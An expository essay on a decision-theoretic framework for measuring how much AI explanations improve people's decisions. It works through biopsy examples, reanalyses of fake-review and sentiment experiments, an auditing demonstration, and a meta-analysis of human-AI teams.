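If the ideal agent already has the scan and the model's prediction, adding the heatmap leaves its score at 0.65. Guo and colleagues prove that the same is true on any task, for any explanation computed from the features and the prediction. The agent could compute the explanation itself, so seeing it can't raise the score. It can't lower the score either, because the agent is free to ignore it. The formal proof relies on a 1950s theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision.

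The proof treats the explanation as a fixed function of the features and prediction, whereas methods such as LIME use randomly altered copies of the input. This randomness doesn't affect the result, because random numbers contain no information about the patient. The prediction also adds no information for an ideal agent, since the model computes it from the features.

An explanation of this kind can therefore help only by making up for its reader's limits. Guo and colleagues describe one kind of reader who misjudges what the features imply. For instance, a doctor might overlook a faint shadow on a scan, and a heatmap highlighting it would bring her beliefs closer to the truth. Another kind has accurate beliefs but doesn't always act on them, perhaps for lack of time. She can check whether the highlighted area fits what she knows about the disease, and rely on the prediction more if it does.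 A reader who knows nothing about how scans or predictions relate to the disease can't make this check and needs direct information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is right.

The result doesn't cover explanations that draw on information the agent lacks. If an auditor wants to know what data a developer used to train a model, features extracted from the model's activations may reveal something that its inputs and outputs do not. The features the agent sees may also leave out something a person knows, such as what a patient told her doctor. Guo and colleagues test for this by checking whether the ideal agent does better when it sees people's decisions as well as the features. If it does, they use the higher score as the ceiling.

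### What the doctor already knows

Even an explanation with useful information will add little if the doctor has already taken that information into account. Guo and colleagues allow for this with a measure called human-complementary value. The evaluator first gives the ideal agent only the decisions people made without the explanation, then measures how much the agent's score rises when it also gets the features.

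Imagine 100 patients, 30 of them ill. Without help, the doctor orders biopsies for 20 patients who are ill and 10 who are not, which gives an average score of 0.55. The features could therefore add up to 0.10. How much the heatmap can add by itself depends on which patients it flags:

- It might flag all 30 patients she chose and ten others, four of whom are ill. Four in ten is too few to justify biopsies for those ten, so the heatmap adds nothing.
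- It might flag 24 of the patients she chose, all ten of the ill patients she missed, and six healthy patients she had rightly left alone. The ideal agent would then order biopsies for everyone whom either the doctor or the heatmap picked, and score 0.57.

Both heatmaps flag 24 ill patients and 16 healthy ones, so a test that ignored the doctor's own decisions would rate them equally.

The behavioural value of an explanation is people's average score with the explanation minus their average score without it, measured in an experiment where both groups see the features and the prediction. Doctors with the heatmap might score above 0.57, because it could help them read the scan, but they can't score above 0.65. The heatmap might also lower their score. A doctor who followed it instead of her own judgement would score 0.54, below the 0.55 she achieved alone.

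The behavioural value can exceed the theoretic value. If doctors had been ordering biopsies for everyone and an explanation persuaded them to order none, their score would rise by 0.20, from 0.30 to 0.50, although information about individual patients is worth only 0.15. Guo and colleagues regard this as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling the doctors that only 30% of patients were ill could have had the same effect.

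*Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post by Hullman, recommends checking that the theoretic value is high, then that the human-complementary value is high, and only then running an experiment with explanations. The first two checks are easy to run because they require only past cases and a sample of people's decisions, but a developer can't use them to choose an explanation. An explanation that carries little information by itself, such as a warning that a model is unreliable, may help most if it leads people to use their own knowledge better.

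### Two experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to data from two earlier experiments. In the first, reported in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Lai and Tan asked crowd workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. A simple model could do this with 87% accuracy.

| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The review only | 51.1% |
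| The review and the model's verdict | 61.9% |
| The verdict and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The verdict and a heatmap of important words | 72.5% |
| The verdict and a statement that the model was 87% accurate | 74.6% |

In the reanalysis, heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points over the verdict alone (95% interval 7 to 13), and similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11). Heatmaps that highlighted random words raised accuracy by 7 (3 to 10). Guo and colleagues note that people had plenty of room to improve, because their decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the possible gain.

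Random highlighting contains no information about whether a review is fake, so the 7-point gain it produced probably came from people following the model more often. Lai and Tan found that participants agreed with the model's verdict on 78.7% of reviews when they saw real heatmaps and 73.4% when they saw random ones. Someone who follows an 87% accurate model on 78.7% of reviews, regardless of whether it is right, will be correct about 71% of the time, which is close to the 72.5% that people achieved with real heatmaps. Telling people the model's accuracy worked at least as well as any of the explanations, and following the model every time would have raised their accuracy to 87%.

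The improvement was real and might be enough for a website that only wants to remove fake reviews. But extra trust helps only when the model is more accurate than its users. To find out whether an explanation helps people judge the model, an evaluator needs to compare it with a placebo, as in the second fraud experiment, and report results separately for the cases the model got wrong.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people a model about as accurate as they were, so that blindly following it would not help. Participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive, and the model was right about 84% of them. Everyone who had the model's help saw its verdict and confidence. Some groups also saw phrases highlighted by either LIME or a person.

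On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the model's verdict and confidence, which was also better than the model alone. With the words that supported the verdict highlighted, they were right 88% of the time. In the reanalysis, the effects of four kinds of highlighting on the two sets of reviews ranged from −2 points to +1. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the model's verdict whether or not it was right.

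Guo and colleagues write that their framework would have predicted this failure, because the highlights contained almost no information that people had not already used. The only exception was one kind of highlighting on the book reviews. The calculation would have been a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that explanations had to fail. Bansal and colleagues had picked unambiguous reviews, so a perfect reader could have scored close to 100%. On the beer reviews, an explanation that got people to read more carefully could therefore have raised scores by up to about 11 points. Guo and colleagues also made their prediction after the results were known. It would be more convincing to calculate the values for several new tasks and publish them before running the experiments.

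The ceilings are uncertain too. Since every review is different, an ideal agent that knew the data could memorise the answers and score 100%. Guo and colleagues prevent this by grouping similar reviews and showing the agent only each review's group. They choose the groups so that the agent does about as well on new cases as on the ones used to estimate the probabilities. But the participants had read the actual reviews, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that people who see more than the agent does could exceed its score. Each sentiment dataset also had only 50 reviews, which is little data for estimating a ceiling.

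### A simulated audit and a stand-in for people

In a third demonstration, Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. An auditor, the language model Qwen3-14B, had to decide whether a model had been trained on toxic comments. It received an input, the model's continuation, and up to five features from a sparse autoencoder. One or two features did not reliably improve the auditor's accuracy, but three, four and five features raised it by 2, 3 and 4 points, respectively.

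The ideal agent gained nothing from features after the third, so the auditor was not using all the information it had. With AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar gap between how informative a tool is and how much it helps an agent succeed. But this audit involved only one pair of models, and Qwen3-14B wrote the feature descriptions that it then read. A person might have found those descriptions more or less helpful.

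A later experiment by some of the same researchers gives a reason to doubt language models as substitutes for people. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers whether Reddit-style posts came from a person or from GPT-5.4. Language models gave the volunteers hints, such as "Look for informal emotive language", but no verdict. The volunteers were right in 51.3% of 21,263 decisions.

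Shu and colleagues used these decisions to train a program that predicts how likely a person is to answer correctly after seeing a particular post and hint. They then trained a language model, Qwen 3.6, to write better hints. If q is the predicted probability of a correct answer, then

reward = 1 + log q, with a minimum of −5

The reward depends on what people are expected to decide, not on whether the model can classify the post or whether anyone likes the hint. In a randomised experiment with 693 new participants, people were right 63.7% of the time with the resulting hints, 55.1% with hints trained on decisions simulated by a language model, and 51.0% with hints that a language-model judge preferred. The model that simulated people's decisions was right 76.4% of the time, so its mistakes were a poor guide to where people needed help.

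This shows that decisions can serve as a training target. *ComplLLM* (2026) applies the same idea, training a language model to find information in a text that would improve on an existing recommendation. But Shu and colleagues had no group without hints, so their final experiment doesn't measure how much the hints add to unaided judgement. The hints also need not describe how the model reached any conclusion. As Shu and colleagues recognise, a hint about informal language implies that a person wrote the post, so some hints may be implicit recommendations. A lender could use the same kind of training to write explanations that discourage appeals. The reward would not prevent this, because it depends only on whether people make the decision that the trainer counts as correct, whatever the explanation's faithfulness or purpose.

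### The meta-analysis of human-AI decisions

Guo and colleagues cite several experiments and a meta-analysis to support their claim that explanations rarely improve decisions. The meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Many experiments had several conditions or measures and so contributed more than one effect size, which means the evidence comes from far fewer than 370 separate groups of people.

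Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of people alone and AI alone. Whether people saw explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to spend less effort on explanations and more on how to divide the work between people and AI.

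The evidence for that advice is rather indirect. Experiments with explanations also differed from those without them in the task, the participants and the AI, and the results varied widely. Comparing people who use an AI with the better of the person or the AI alone also doesn't measure the behavioural value of an explanation. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and an explanation raises the accuracy of people using it from 80% to 85%. The explanation has helped, even though people still do worse than the AI alone. Experiments that randomly assign explanations, such as Bansal and colleagues', are better evidence of whether explanations help.

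Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked whether participants in the same 74 papers were told the correct answer after each case. Only 24 of the 172 effect sizes from conditions with explanations involved this feedback. In those 24, the human and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by an estimated 0.30 standard deviations, but the interval was wide (−0.18 to 0.48). In the other 148, they did worse by 0.31 (0.11 to 0.48).

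Feedback could help people learn when to trust a model, something the ideal agent knows from the start. But none of the papers deliberately varied feedback, so the difference may have other causes, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. Feedback alone is also not enough. Bansal and colleagues' participants received it after every review and still gained nothing from explanations, and Shu and colleagues' volunteers received it but performed barely better than chance.

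### Choosing the utility function and the true state

The biopsy results depend on the score of 0.5 for not doing a biopsy. That score reflects a judgement about how bad missing a disease is compared with performing an unnecessary procedure. The next table shows the results for the same heatmap under a different judgement.

| Score for no biopsy | Best score with no signals | Best score with full information | Best score with the heatmap alone | Share of possible gain |
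|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 27% |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0% |

The heatmap has no value in the last row because a biopsy requires a 70% chance of disease, and even flagged patients have only a 60% chance. Two patients with the same scan could reasonably want different scores. In the second fraud experiment, the researchers made the same kind of judgement when they set the costs in percent dollar regret.

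When people disagree about the utility function, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating an explanation's lowest value over a range of utility functions. If the range includes every possible threshold for ordering a biopsy, the lowest value is always zero, because a doctor whose threshold is zero will order one whatever she learns. The calculation is informative only if somebody limits the range to thresholds that people could defend.

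Hullman adds that researchers should tell participants how their decisions will be scored, because participants may otherwise make good decisions by one standard and look incompetent by another. Hullman says researchers can't learn anything when the standards differ, which seems too strong. If doctors with heatmaps miss fewer tumours and order no more biopsies, a hospital has learned something useful even if nobody gave the doctors a scoring rule. The mismatch matters more when an explanation reduces one kind of mistake and increases another.

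The framework also requires cases in which the evaluator knows the true state, and these can be hard to find. Guo and colleagues' medical demonstration used public chest X-rays. The images had a human-complementary value of about 0.12, but the explanations added little by themselves. To get a true state, they defined heart dysfunction by the results of two blood tests. They inferred the "human decisions" by applying rules to radiology reports, so the data included no doctor's actual decision about a biopsy. A hospital that used its own biopsy records would have a different problem, because it would know the results mainly for patients its doctors already suspected were ill.

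### Explanations that are not for decisions

Guo and colleagues also apply their framework to an applicant who has been refused a loan. She chooses how to change her application, and the framework scores her higher the closer the model's output gets to the one she wants. This scoring suits an applicant who accepts the model and wants to meet its criteria. It doesn't reward an applicant for proving that the lender's records were wrong or that the model discriminates.

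An evaluator could instead define the state as whether the refusal contained an error, and the action as whether to appeal. These definitions would work for Shanklin and colleagues' imaginary applicant, whose card company had misreported her credit utilisation. But they would give no value to reasons that didn't change whether an applicant appealed, even though the law entitles every refused applicant to reasons, including one who would never have appealed.

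A reader of *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* raised a related difficulty in the comments. A program might advise a student not to study physics because she would probably regret it, and explain that the physics department mistreats women. Some students might enrol out of indignation. Measured by later regret, the explanation has made their decisions worse, even though it gave them information they cared about. Hullman agreed that a fuller account of explanations should cover cases where the decision problem is misspecified. This case is difficult because the student may discover what she values only by reading the explanation, too late for the evaluator to include it in the utility function.

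Explanations can also help people decide who is responsible for an accident. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a paper about software that acts on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, describes a study by Omeiza and colleagues of self-driving cars. Some participants learned why a car had done one thing instead of another, while others learned only why it had acted as it did. The two groups understood the car about equally well, but the first was significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. An evaluator can treat this as a decision problem if people agree on who was accountable, but there is no agreed answer to score against when they disagree about what a manufacturer owes other road users.

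The framework can also cover scientific understanding, because an evaluator can score beliefs as well as actions. Hullman suggests asking people for probabilities and scoring them with a rule under which honest answers do best. In an audit, this could show whether people failed to learn from an explanation or learned from it but failed to act. However, the evaluator has to list the possible states beforehand, so the framework can test a discovery only after someone has made it. For example, now that researchers have found features that track whether a model recognises a person or thing, they could test whether people who see those features are better at predicting when the model will make something up.
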